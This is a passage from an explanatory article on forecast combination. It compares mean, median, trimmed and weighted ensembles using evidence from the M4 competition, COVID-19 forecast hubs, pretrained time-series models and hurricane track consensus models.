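- ARIMA, which forecasts a series from its own past values and past errors. The software first decides how many times to difference the data, then starts from four simple versions and adjusts the best one until no small change improves it.
- A version of the Theta method, which removes any seasonal pattern and then combines a straight trend line with a second line that exaggerates the short-term curves in the data. This version chooses the degree of exaggeration separately for each series.

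For each future period, they took the median of the four forecasts, which leaves out the highest and the lowest. If ARIMA projected a fall and the other three models projected a rise, the combined forecast rose. Finally, they replaced any negative forecast with zero, because the data contained no negative values.

The next table shows how much higher each alternative's sMAPE was than the median's. A negative number means that the alternative did better.

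| Alternative | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 12.3% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Complex smoothing | 10.8% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 21.4% | 2.1% | 124.2% | 8.5% |
| ARIMA | 11.0% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 0.7% | 7.1% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Theta | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| Simple mean of the four | 0.9% | 0.7% | −0.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 16.0% | 0.3% |

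The median beat every member at every frequency. On MASE, it lost to Theta by 0.2 per cent on yearly series and to ARIMA by 3.9 per cent on hourly series. Theta was the best member overall in hindsight, and it was also a natural choice beforehand because an earlier version had won the previous competition. The median's gain of 2.6 per cent over Theta therefore roughly holds whether the best member is picked beforehand or in hindsight. On yearly series, the other three models were so much worse than Theta that the median only drew level with it.

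The best member also changed with the frequency. Complex smoothing, the worst of the four overall, was the best on daily series but failed badly on hourly ones, where its error was more than double the median's. That failure explains most of the difference between the median and the mean. The two were almost equally accurate wherever all four models worked, but the mean was 16 per cent worse on hourly data. Only 414 of the 100,000 series were hourly, so the median's advantage there barely affects the overall score.

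In a test on monthly data, the whole procedure took between 1.9 and 4.5 seconds per series, while exponential smoothing alone took less than a second. The procedure improved on Comb's OWA by 5.6 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the far more elaborate runner-up.

### Accuracy risk

*Forecasting large collections of time series* (Li, Li and Kang, 2023) describes how the runner-up worked. Its designers computed 42 features of each series, such as the strength of its trend. Using series whose outcomes they knew, they trained a boosted-tree model to turn those features into weights for nine forecasting methods, so each new series got its own weights. Because the model had so many series to learn from, its fitted weights were another exception to the combination puzzle.

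Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, found that a much simpler rule was almost as accurate as the runner-up and easier to implement. The rule starts with the same nine methods, drops those with low accuracy or highly correlated errors, and combines the rest with a trimmed mean.

Lichtendahl and Winkler also measured accuracy risk, the risk of a very bad forecast, which an average score can hide. Suppose one method has an error of 10 per cent on each of twenty series, while another has 8 per cent on nineteen of them and 48 per cent on the twentieth. Both average 10 per cent, but the standard deviation across series is zero for the first and 8.7 points for the second. A retailer who would lose a customer over one empty shelf should prefer the first. They found that their trimmed mean, and a trimmed mean of all nine methods, had lower accuracy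 risk than either the runner-up or the simple mean of the nine. This is plausible, because learned weights can favour a method that happens to fail on a particular series, whereas trimming drops whichever forecast is most extreme.

How to read the M4 ranking also depends on how much accuracy risk matters. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) reports an objection by Egrioglu and Fildes that, because the errors are skewed, the ranking should use each method's median error instead of its average. Using medians would keep a few huge errors from determining the order. But a method could fail badly on a tenth of all series and its median error would hardly change, so a ranking by medians would barely reflect how well combinations prevent such failures.

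Combining forecasts cannot prevent a bad forecast that every method makes. Agathangelou and colleagues reran the ten best methods and examined the four hardest series at each frequency. Except on hourly data, the ten methods made nearly identical errors on most of these series. This is partly a result of how the series were chosen, since a series has a high average error mainly when all the methods fail on it.

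### Choosing which members to keep

Castle and colleagues recommend averaging across "non-poisonous" methods, which leaves open how to recognise a poisonous one. A member can harm a combination by being inaccurate or by failing badly now and then, and it can be useless because it duplicates another member. Wang, Kang and Li (2022), in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, built an algorithm that checks for all three problems:

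1. Fit each member to the earlier part of a series and forecast the later part, which is as long as the real forecast horizon.
2. Drop members with unusually erratic errors. The test uses the variance of each member's absolute errors, and the cut-off is the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles.
3. Compute the average squared error of the remaining members minus their spread. By the ambiguity decomposition, this equals the squared error of their simple mean.
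4. Find the member whose removal would reduce that number most.
5. Remove it if the reduction is at least 5 per cent, and repeat. Stop when no removal achieves that or only two members remain.

A small example shows how an inaccurate member can remain in a combination. Members A, B and C are all unbiased. A and B each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. C has a higher error variance of 1.5, but its errors have a correlation of only about 0.24 with those of A and B.

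| Members kept | Their average error variance | Error variance of their simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A and C | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| A, B and C | 1.17 | 0.72 |

A rule based only on individual accuracy would drop C because that lowers the average variance from 1.17 to 1.00, but the variance of the simple mean would rise from 0.72 to 0.95. The algorithm compares the figures in the last column and keeps all three, because removing any of them would make the mean less accurate. If the covariances stayed the same, adding C would improve on the mean of A and B until C's error variance reached about 3.5.

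Diversity rarely helps this much in real pools. Wang, Kang and Li tested several versions of the algorithm on the M4 series. They started with nine methods, including three naive ones and a neural network, and took the simple mean of the forecasts that remained.

| Criterion for trimming | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 12.46 | 1.656 |
| Robustness only | 12.31 | 1.623 |
| Diversity only | 14.85 | 2.266 |
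| Accuracy only | 12.11 | 1.518 |
| All three | 12.10 | 1.518 |

Trimming by accuracy alone achieved nearly the whole gain. Selecting for diversity alone was much worse than not trimming, since the forecasts that differ most from the others are often bad. The authors conclude that diversity doesn't always need attention. To decide when it does, they use the ratio of the members' spread to their average squared error, which is the proportion by which averaging reduces that error. They recommend trimming by accuracy alone when the ratio is below 0.2, and by all three criteria when it is above 0.5.

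Choosing the initial methods carefully may matter more than the rule used to trim them. The simple mean of Petropoulos and Svetunkov's four models had an sMAPE of about 11.9, lower than any trimmed version of this nine-method pool, although the two studies did not use exactly the same series.

### Power quality in two electricity grids

Neural networks have improved greatly since 2018, but the first to beat the M4 winner did so by combining forecasts. In 2019, after the M4 outcomes were public, Oreshkin and colleagues reached an OWA of 0.795 with the median forecast of 180 networks. The networks differed in the error measure used for training, the length of history they received and their random starting values. The result overturned M4's finding that pure machine learning performed poorly, but it still supports combining forecasts.

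Standard statistical models still gain from combination too. In *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters*, Domagk, Feistel and colleagues (2026) studied disturbances such as flicker and voltage imbalance in the German and Estonian transmission grids. For each of 716 three-year weekly series, they used the first 105 weeks to forecast the last 52. They formed all 247 possible groups of two or more from eight models and combined each group by mean, median and two kinds of accuracy-based weights, giving 988 combinations.

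The best combination was the median of four models, with an sMAPE of 17.68 per cent against 18.22 for the best single model. It was more accurate in 62 per cent of the comparisons. In those cases its median gain was about 4 per cent, so the typical gain over all the series was smaller. One of the four members repeated the values from a year earlier. Alone, that member's error was 15 per cent higher than the best model's, but it presumably made different mistakes, as member C did.

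The comparison gives combining an advantage, because the authors picked both winners on the test data, from 988 combinations but only eight single models. The hundredth-best combination had an sMAPE of 18.19, barely below the best single model's, so a combination chosen at random would probably have done worse than that model. However, the single model was also picked in hindsight, and an operator choosing one beforehand might have done worse. Domagk and colleagues found that the choice of models to combine mattered more than the rule for combining them.

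### Pretrained models

Since about 2023, developers have trained large models on huge collections of time series from many fields. These models can forecast a new series without being fitted to it, so it is easy to run several and combine their forecasts. Garza and Rosillo (2025), in *TimeCopilot*, took the median forecast of three leading models, Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex, and tested it on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with more than 144,000 series from 24 datasets. The median had the best overall result of all reproducible entries, ahead of each of the three models alone, and the computing cost about $24.

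The three members were well suited to combining because they were almost equally accurate. In the *Chronos-2* (2026) tests on GIFT-Eval, their point forecasts had errors 30.2, 29.5 and 27.6 per cent below a simple baseline's, so the worst member's error was less than 4 per cent above the best's. If the standard deviations of their errors differ by the same proportion, the condition derived earlier for two forecasts implies that averaging the best and the worst would help unless their error correlation exceeded about 0.93.

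Such a lead may not last long. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) tested a newer single model, TimesFM 3.0, which ranked first on at least five of eight measures in every set of tests. Its errors on short-horizon GIFT-Eval series were up to 8 per cent lower than those of Chronos-2. The median of the three 2025 models might well be less accurate than TimesFM 3.0. A fairer test would combine TimesFM 3.0 with other models of its generation.

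The gain over a model chosen beforehand can also be small. In *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025) trained a small general model and then briefly retrained copies of it on particular kinds of data, such as hourly or monthly series. For each new dataset they either picked the copy that did best on recent observations or fitted a weighted combination. The combination was only slightly more accurate, and they doubted that the difference justified running several models. Copies of one model probably share many of their errors. Fracarolli and Riezler, by contrast, kept two pretrained models in their intensive-care pool purely for diversity, because their errors were the least correlated with those of the other trained models.

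In a broader test, *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared 31 methods of combining forecasts from 11 models, one of them pretrained. Here, combinations typically beat single models, even those chosen for their past accuracy.

One bad model can still make the simple mean less accurate, even in a modern pool. In *REATS* (2026), a pool of small neural networks included one with an average squared error of 1.67. The pool's mean forecast had an error of 0.32, far lower than that network's but still higher than the best single model's.

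## COVID-19 deaths: why a forecasting hub moved from the mean to the median

Researchers had time to rerun the M4 methods and drop a bad one before combining the rest. But the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had to combine live forecasts from dozens of teams every week, and some were wildly wrong. It began with the mean in April 2020 and switched to the median that July.

### How the hub worked

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) created the hub with a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Some models simulated how infection spreads, while others extrapolated recent trends or used neural networks.

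Each week, the teams forecast how many new deaths every state would report in each of the next four weeks. A forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, from 1 to 99 per cent. The hub combined these one level at a time (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*). For example, the combined 90 per cent quantile for Ohio was the mean (later the median) of the teams' 90 per cent quantiles for Ohio. Averaging the teams' probabilities instead would give wider intervals whenever the teams disagreed, as the section on prediction intervals explains. The CDC used the hub's combination in its official communications.

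To score all the quantiles together, the hub uses the weighted interval score (WIS), which is twice the average pinball loss over the K quantiles:

WIS = (2/K) × sum of the K pinball losses

Suppose a team's 25, 50 and 75 per cent quantiles for next week's deaths are 80, 100 and 130, and 150 people die. The pinball losses are 17.5, 25 and 15, and the WIS is twice their average, or 38.3. If 100 people had died, the WIS would have been 8.3. The score is in deaths, and lower is better. If a team gave the same number for every quantile, its WIS would equal that number's absolute error.

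The name comes from an equivalent formula that pairs the quantiles into prediction intervals. Each interval contributes a percentage of its width plus any distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and these contributions are then averaged. The percentage is 2.5 per cent for a 95 per cent interval and 25 per cent for a 50 per cent interval.

Teams often skipped weeks or states, and some weeks were much harder to forecast than others. Studies of the hub therefore use a relative WIS, which compares each pair of models only on the forecasts that both made. Scores are scaled so that a baseline model gets 1. The baseline repeats the latest weekly count, with wider uncertainty for weeks further ahead.

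### Ohio's backlog of deaths

Forecasts went badly wrong because of problems such as software errors, mistaken assumptions or a sudden jump in the reported data. Ray, Brooks and colleagues described one case in a blog post in April 2021. In the week ending 13 February 2021, Ohio reported a large batch of deaths that had happened earlier. On 15 February, about a third of the forecasts for the state predicted far more deaths than it had ever reported. By 22 February, those deaths appeared in the data for earlier weeks, and the spike was gone.

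The median of the forecasts stayed reasonable that week, although with a third of the forecasts far too high, it would have risen to about the upper quartile of the sound ones. The mean failed, and so did a weighted mean that gave the extreme forecasts little weight.

By then the hub had been using the median for more than six months. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, date the switch to the week of 28 July 2020. Until then the organisers had compared the forecasts with recent death counts by eye and left out those that looked wrong. The median let them include every forecast that passed basic checks.

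Removing outliers by hand is risky in an epidemic because deaths sometimes grow exponentially. Ray and colleagues found that occasionally only one or two models correctly predicted such growth, and a strict screen might have removed those models. The median also ignores a lone correct forecast, but it doesn't require anyone to decide each week which teams to believe.

An October 2020 blog post by Brooks, Ray and colleagues supported the switch. It compared the median, the mean and a weighted mean on death forecasts made since April. The weighted mean used the weights that would have given the lowest WIS over the previous four weeks. The median and the weighted mean were both more accurate than the simple mean on nearly every date, and neither was clearly better. For California in June, a few teams' very high upper quantiles had a large effect on the mean but a much smaller one on the median.

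### How often a single team did better

Over the long run, no team's forecasts beat the hub's combined forecast. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared it with 27 other models on weekly deaths from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The hub used the mean to combine forecasts for the first three months and the median for nearly all the rest.

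| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub's combination | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

The last row shows that a model can be sound most of the time and still have the worst average score. That model's coverage was close to that of Karlen-pypm, one of the best models, but its score was more than three times the baseline's, probably because of a few enormous misses.

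The combination beat the team that turned out to be best by only about 3 per cent, but a health official could not have known in 2020 which team that would be. Taylor and Taylor tested following whichever team had the best record so far in each state. For new deaths, this approach had a WIS about 20 per cent worse than the simple mean's.

When Cramer and colleagues ranked 28 models for each place, week and horizon, the combination came first less often than any other model, and so less than one time in twenty. Yet it was the only model to finish in the top half more than 75 per cent of the time. Even in mid-January 2021, when its one-week-ahead forecasts had their highest error, only 9 of 26 other models did better. Its worst four-week-ahead forecasts were for early December 2020, when 15 of the 26 did better.

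The combination also shared its members' common errors. The models generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the combination's 95 per cent intervals contained less than 80 per cent of the outcomes.

### Weights based on past accuracy

If some teams are reliably more accurate than others, giving them more weight should improve the combined forecast. Ray and colleagues tested this for the mean and the median. They called a combination trained if it used past accuracy to choose or weight the teams, and untrained if every team counted equally.

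Their main trained method first selects the ten teams with the lowest relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks. Each team then gets a weight proportional to

exp(−θ × relative WIS)

When θ is zero, the ten weights are equal. For two teams with scores of 0.6 and 1.0, a θ of 2 gives the better team 2.2 times the weight of the other, and a θ of 10 gives it 55 times. Every week, a search found the θ that would have worked best over the recent past. The trained mean is the weighted average of the teams' quantiles. The trained median is roughly the point where the running total of the weights reaches one half when the teams' quantiles are listed from lowest to highest.

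Ray and colleagues developed these methods on forecasts from late July 2020 to the end of April 2021. On 3 May 2021 they settled on four of them, the trained and untrained versions of the mean and the median, which they tested on new forecasts until 14 March 2022. They trained the weights only on data that was available at the time.

With equal weights, the median had a better average score than the mean in most of the comparisons, and its worst score was also better. The two were about equally accurate in most weeks, but the mean occasionally did very badly. With trained weights, the difference was smaller. Selecting ten teams with good records presumably removed many of the outliers, though a selected team could still produce a bad forecast.

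Training improved forecasts of both cases and deaths in the first period. In the second period, it still improved forecasts of deaths, and the trained median beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. But it made forecasts of cases worse. Compared with the equally weighted median, average WIS was about 2,387 higher for the trained median and about 2,005 higher for the trained mean.

The case forecasts failed because different teams were best at different times. One strong team, LNQ-ens1, stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, and much of its weight moved to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Because the weights depended on past scores, Karlen-pypm's weight rose just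 as its accuracy fell. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because reported cases give some warning of them. Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes forecast deaths well throughout, so their past scores were a good guide to their later accuracy. Cases have no comparable early signal, and many of the models with the best records were extrapolating the latest trend, which works in most weeks but fails at a peak. In Oklahoma in January 2021, two such models held about 80 per cent of the weight in one trained combination of case forecasts.

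Ray and colleagues also calculated, in hindsight, which weights would have been best each week. One week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's, which limits what any method based on past scores can achieve. Capping each team's weight at 20 or 30 per cent made case forecasts much more accurate, mainly around the peaks, and barely affected death forecasts. This test was retrospective, but the hub adopted the 30 per cent cap in January 2022.

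The median's quantiles tended to be lower than the mean's. Forecasts of cases were already too low, so the median made their calibration worse. For deaths, the intervals were too narrow with either method, and neither was consistently better calibrated. Combining forecasts quantile by quantile produces intervals about as wide as a typical model's, so it does little to help when most models are overconfident.

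Ray and colleagues recommended the equally weighted median because officials need forecasts that stay stable when a team fails. They accepted trained weights where some teams had a stable record of good forecasts. The hub adopted the trained median for deaths in November 2021, although Taylor and Taylor date that change to late September.

### Evidence for the mean and for weights

Some early results favoured the mean. In *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) studied forecasts of cumulative deaths from the first months of the pandemic. The mean did well in the places with the most deaths, while the median and some trimmed means did better elsewhere. When they later extended the data to the 40 weeks ending on 23 January 2021, weighting teams by past accuracy worked best overall, and the mean generally beat the median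 except in the first ten weeks.

Their 2022 study reached a different conclusion. It covered 88 weeks of forecasts for cumulative deaths and 84 weeks for new deaths, both ending in January 2022. It used the first ten weeks only to set the weights and the amount of trimming. The table shows each method's improvement in WIS over the simple mean, with negative numbers for methods that did worse.

| Method | New deaths | Cumulative deaths, first 39 weeks | Cumulative deaths, last 39 weeks |
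|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6.6% | 8.9% | 65.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.8% | 8.4% | 60.4% |
| Mean weighted by past accuracy | 3.8% | 7.6% | 33.9% |
| Best member chosen beforehand | −19.7% | −9.5% | 38.8% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the different periods studied. The earlier study ended well within the first 39 weeks, when the median, the trimmed mean and the weighted mean were almost equally accurate. From April 2021, outliers made the mean very inaccurate and also made the weighted mean less accurate, because it still averages the forecasts. Over the whole 78 weeks, 13 of the 25 individual models that Taylor and Taylor compared beat the mean on 95 per cent intervals for cumulative deaths, but none beat the median.

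The period can't fully explain the results, because even in the first 39 weeks the median was 9 per cent better than the mean. The two studies also used different sets of models. The 2020 data included 30 per cent more forecasts than the hub's own combination, including some the hub had never screened, while the 2022 study kept only forecasts that had passed the hub's screening. Stricter screening should have helped the mean, but the hub had stopped removing outliers by eye when it switched to the median. Taylor and Taylor conclude that outliers were clearly more common in the later data.

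Ray and colleagues also question the earlier result because Taylor and Taylor did not appear to have used the death counts available when each forecast was due. Weights trained on corrected counts can have a substantial advantage over weights a hub could have calculated at the time.

In the 2022 study, weighting by past accuracy still produced the best 95 per cent intervals for new deaths, about 12 per cent better than the mean's, compared with 8 per cent for the median. The median was ahead only when the score covered all the quantiles. Outliers were a much smaller problem in forecasts of new deaths, so the case for the median over a weighted mean is weaker there.

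The mean could have performed almost as well as the median if it had included only compartmental models, which divide the population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and estimate how people move between them. For cumulative deaths, the mean of these models was 40 per cent better than the mean of all the models, while the median of all the models was 43 per cent better. Simple time-series models may have forecast poorly when the reported totals jumped suddenly. But this comparison relied on hindsight, and a forecaster using the median would not have needed to know which type of model to leave out.

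### The same change in Europe

A European hub that opened in March 2021 and covered 32 countries also started with the mean, although the US hub had abandoned it eight months earlier. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) reports that highly anomalous forecasts made the combined intervals extremely wide. The hub switched to the median on 26 July 2021.

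They then recalculated the combinations for the whole year to March 2022. The table gives each combination's average score relative to a baseline, which again scores 1.

| Weeks ahead | Cases, mean | Cases, median | Deaths, mean | Deaths, weighted mean | Deaths, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
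| 4 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

For forecasts of deaths up to three weeks ahead, the simple mean was less accurate than repeating the latest count. Weighting the mean by past accuracy removed most of the error caused by outliers, probably because the teams that produced them had poor records. Weighting did not improve the median. For forecasts of cases one week ahead, the mean was slightly more accurate than the median, as expected when few models fail.

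The European hub also had fewer forecasts to combine in many countries, sometimes only three, so a single bad forecast moved the mean further. This may partly explain why the mean did so badly.

Sherratt and colleagues found that the hub's combination beat 83 per cent of the individual models' scores for cases and 91 per cent for deaths. A smaller study of Germany and Poland found no such advantage. It covered only ten weeks and 13 models, according to Taylor and Taylor.

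Trained weights worked less well in Europe than in the United States. When Ray and colleagues applied their four methods to the European forecasts, the two trained methods did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half the European teams covered only a few countries. Selecting the ten best teams overall therefore left some countries with very few forecasts to combine, which removed much of the benefit of averaging.

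### AI-written models and revised data

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) reported that forecasting programs written by Google's AI system beat the US hub's combination of forecasts for COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and a search procedure decides which versions to develop further. For each forecast date, the system selected a model using the preceding six weeks of data. Its average WIS over the season was 26, against 29 for the hub's combination.

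Aygün and colleagues ran the test retrospectively, using data as they stood on 1 May 2025, whereas the hub's teams had worked from the figures available each week. Hospitals report late and correct earlier numbers, so the AI system had more accurate recent figures than its competitors.

To measure how much this mattered, Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed. The AI system and the hub's combination were equally accurate where the figure changed by no more than 1 per cent, but the AI system's WIS was 31 per cent lower where it changed by more than 25 per cent. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total difference. Bracher and Funk attribute almost all of the 11 per cent gain to the revised data. Even so, matching a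 combination of expert teams is a strong result for automatically written software.

A live test in the 2025–26 season removed this advantage. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, used a revised version of the system to forecast influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections. They combined several AI-written models instead of selecting one, and submitted the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Their forecasts matched or beat the hubs' combinations and, as Bracher and Funk report, ranked first on the leaderboard for all three diseases.

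Combining the models may have contributed to this success, but the comparison can't show how much, because the researchers also changed other parts of the system and the season was different. Bracher and Funk warn that relative accuracy can vary a lot over time.

An equally weighted median would make little use of such a strong member, because in a pool of 40 teams the best forecast takes up one place in the ordered list, just like the worst. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, the AI system should get extra weight if it stays ahead for several seasons. Karlen-pypm led the case rankings for only a few weeks, which is a reason to wait for that longer record.

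## Weather and climate: a strong new model, shared errors, and the range of an ensemble

In 2025, hurricane forecasters had to judge Google DeepMind's new AI model by tests on past storms, without a full season of live forecasts. The model beat most of the combinations they had relied on for years.

### How forecasters average storm tracks

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts where a storm's centre will be at set times over the next five days. Its forecasters consult many models and several combinations of them, which meteorologists call consensus aids. The simplest aid for tracks is the mean of the member models' predicted positions, known as TVCA in the Atlantic and TVCE in the eastern Pacific. If one model puts the centre 60 miles too far west and another 40 miles too far east, their mean is 10 miles too far west.

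The large physics-based models finish too late to be averaged directly. *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the noon run of the main American model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), is ready about an hour after the official forecast goes out. The NHC therefore takes the run from six hours earlier and shifts its track so that the predicted noon position matches the storm's actual one. A more elaborate aid, HCCA, weights its members by past performance and tries to correct their biases.

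Before 2025, no single model reliably beat these aids. HCCA, TVCA and a third aid were about as good as the official forecast in an Atlantic comparison that covered the 2023 to 2025 seasons and left out DeepMind. The European model was the best single model, but it had about 5 per cent less skill than the aids at most lead times. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a crude baseline, which uses only the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. If the gap was five percentage points and the aids had 70 per cent skill, the European model's errors were about a sixth larger than theirs.

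Choosing a single model was also risky because the best one often changes from season to season, as Hogsett and Santos note in *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*. The European model and the GFS were the best individual track models in 2024, according to PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?*. In 2025, the GFS had the largest five-day error of any model in the NHC's Atlantic comparison, apart from the baseline.

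### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

In 2025, DeepMind's forecast for each storm was itself an average of 50 possible tracks produced by its model. The table gives average track errors from the verification report in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km). Each row compares all the forecasts on the same cases.

| Basin and lead time | DeepMind | Official forecast | HCCA | Simple mean (TVCA or TVCE) | European model | GFS |
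|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 hours | 26.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| Atlantic, 48 hours | 41.4 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 78.9 |
| Atlantic, 72 hours | 66.5 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic, 96 hours | 111.7 | 113.9 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 126.2 | 221.3 |
| Atlantic, 120 hours | 173.1 | 168.5 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 174.5 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 hours | 27.5 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
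| Eastern Pacific, 48 hours | 38.7 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours | 45.3 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 64.7 | 71.0 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, 96 hours | 56.7 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 91.4 | 99.8 | 119.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 87.3 | 111.9 | 121.3 | 128.3 | 136.1 | 159.1 |

DeepMind's three-day forecast errors were about 30 per cent lower than the simple mean's in both basins. Its lead over the official forecast grew with time in the eastern Pacific but disappeared by the fifth day in the Atlantic, where HCCA was then the most accurate. The five-day figures are based on only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The comparison also excludes the first two Atlantic and first five Pacific storms because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

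The simple mean did worse than the European model at four and five days in the Atlantic, most likely because a few of its members made very bad forecasts. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* reported that the GFS had an average five-day error of more than 500 miles for Hurricane Melissa because it kept predicting a turn out to sea. One member that is 500 miles off moves the mean of six members by about 83 miles.

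DeepMind did even better in the following season. Up to 6 September 2026, it had the lowest track errors of all publicly available guidance across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its five-day errors were up to 30 per cent lower than the official forecast's. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reported that it was still ahead of the official track forecast in mid-October. Up to early September, its forecasts of intensity, the storm's maximum wind speed, were as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the best.

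Average error also doesn't measure how much forecasts change from one run to the next. DeepMind had the lowest overall track error for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its forecasts jumped around while the official forecast moved gradually east. The NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a track that swings every six hours.

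### Whether anyone could have picked it beforehand

There was good evidence for DeepMind's model before the 2025 season began. Engadget's *Google DeepMind is sharing its AI forecasts with the National Weather Service* reports the company's claim at launch that, for storms from the previous two years, its five-day position forecasts were on average 87 miles closer to the actual track than the European ensemble's. Outside experts could also run the model on past storms, and Norcross (2026) recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that the results were excellent and persuaded the NHC to consider the forecasts in real time. But for most of the season nobody knew how much weight to give the forecasts.

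That caution was reasonable, because good results on past cases don't always carry over to live forecasting, as the revised hospital data in the COVID-19 test showed, and a model with no live record might fail on an unusual storm. A user who relied on the official records would have picked the European model for 2025, and its errors in the Atlantic at three days were 54 per cent higher than DeepMind's. DeepMind's model was therefore the best member in hindsight in 2025, and by spring 2026 it was also the obvious choice in advance. Results from that season up to October supported the choice. This is stronger evidence for using a single model than most of the competitions provide, although two seasons are a short record in a field where the leader often changes.

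### What one strong member adds to an average

The National Hurricane Center combines DeepMind's model with others. Its *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated in June 2026, lists the model as one of six equally weighted members of the simple track consensus. HCCA's list of members does not include it.

The 2025 errors give a rough idea of how much that one-sixth share helps. At three days in the Atlantic, the old consensus had an average error of 98.8 nautical miles and DeepMind 66.5. If these are treated as standard deviations and the two forecasts' errors are assumed to have a correlation of 0.5, giving DeepMind one sixth of the weight would lower the consensus error to about 88, a tenth less than before but still a third more than DeepMind alone. The best weight on DeepMind would have been about 85 per cent, and that mixture would beat DeepMind by only 2 per cent. By the condition for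 beating the better of two forecasts, an even split would have beaten DeepMind only if the correlation was below 0.27.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) added four older AI models to a six-member track consensus, using storms from 2023 that were not in the models' training data. Each improved the consensus by up to 5 per cent, and all four together by 11 per cent at five days. The best of them, Google's GraphCast, had five-day errors 28 per cent smaller than those of the best conventional model, so averaging removed most of its advantage.

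Averaging is still useful when one model is better than the rest, because it limits the error if that model fails. The AI models also make different mistakes from the physics-based ones. When Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf coast in October 2026, the European and American physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, while the AI models tended to put it farther east. The storm came ashore at Destin, Florida, close to DeepMind's forecast. A consensus of only physics-based models would have kept their shared error, however many it included.

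The AI models also shared an error in 2023, when they forecast winds that were much too weak. Adding all four to the intensity consensus made it worse at every lead time, even after a partial correction for bias. The study attributes the error partly to the training data, a reconstruction of past weather in which the strongest winds are already too low, and partly to training that minimised the average error over the whole map. That measure penalises a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place twice, for wind where there was none and for missing the wind where the storm was, so a weaker, wider storm gets a better score. Forecasters average storms' positions and peak winds separately because averaging whole wind maps would similarly turn several intense storms in slightly different places into one broad, weak storm.

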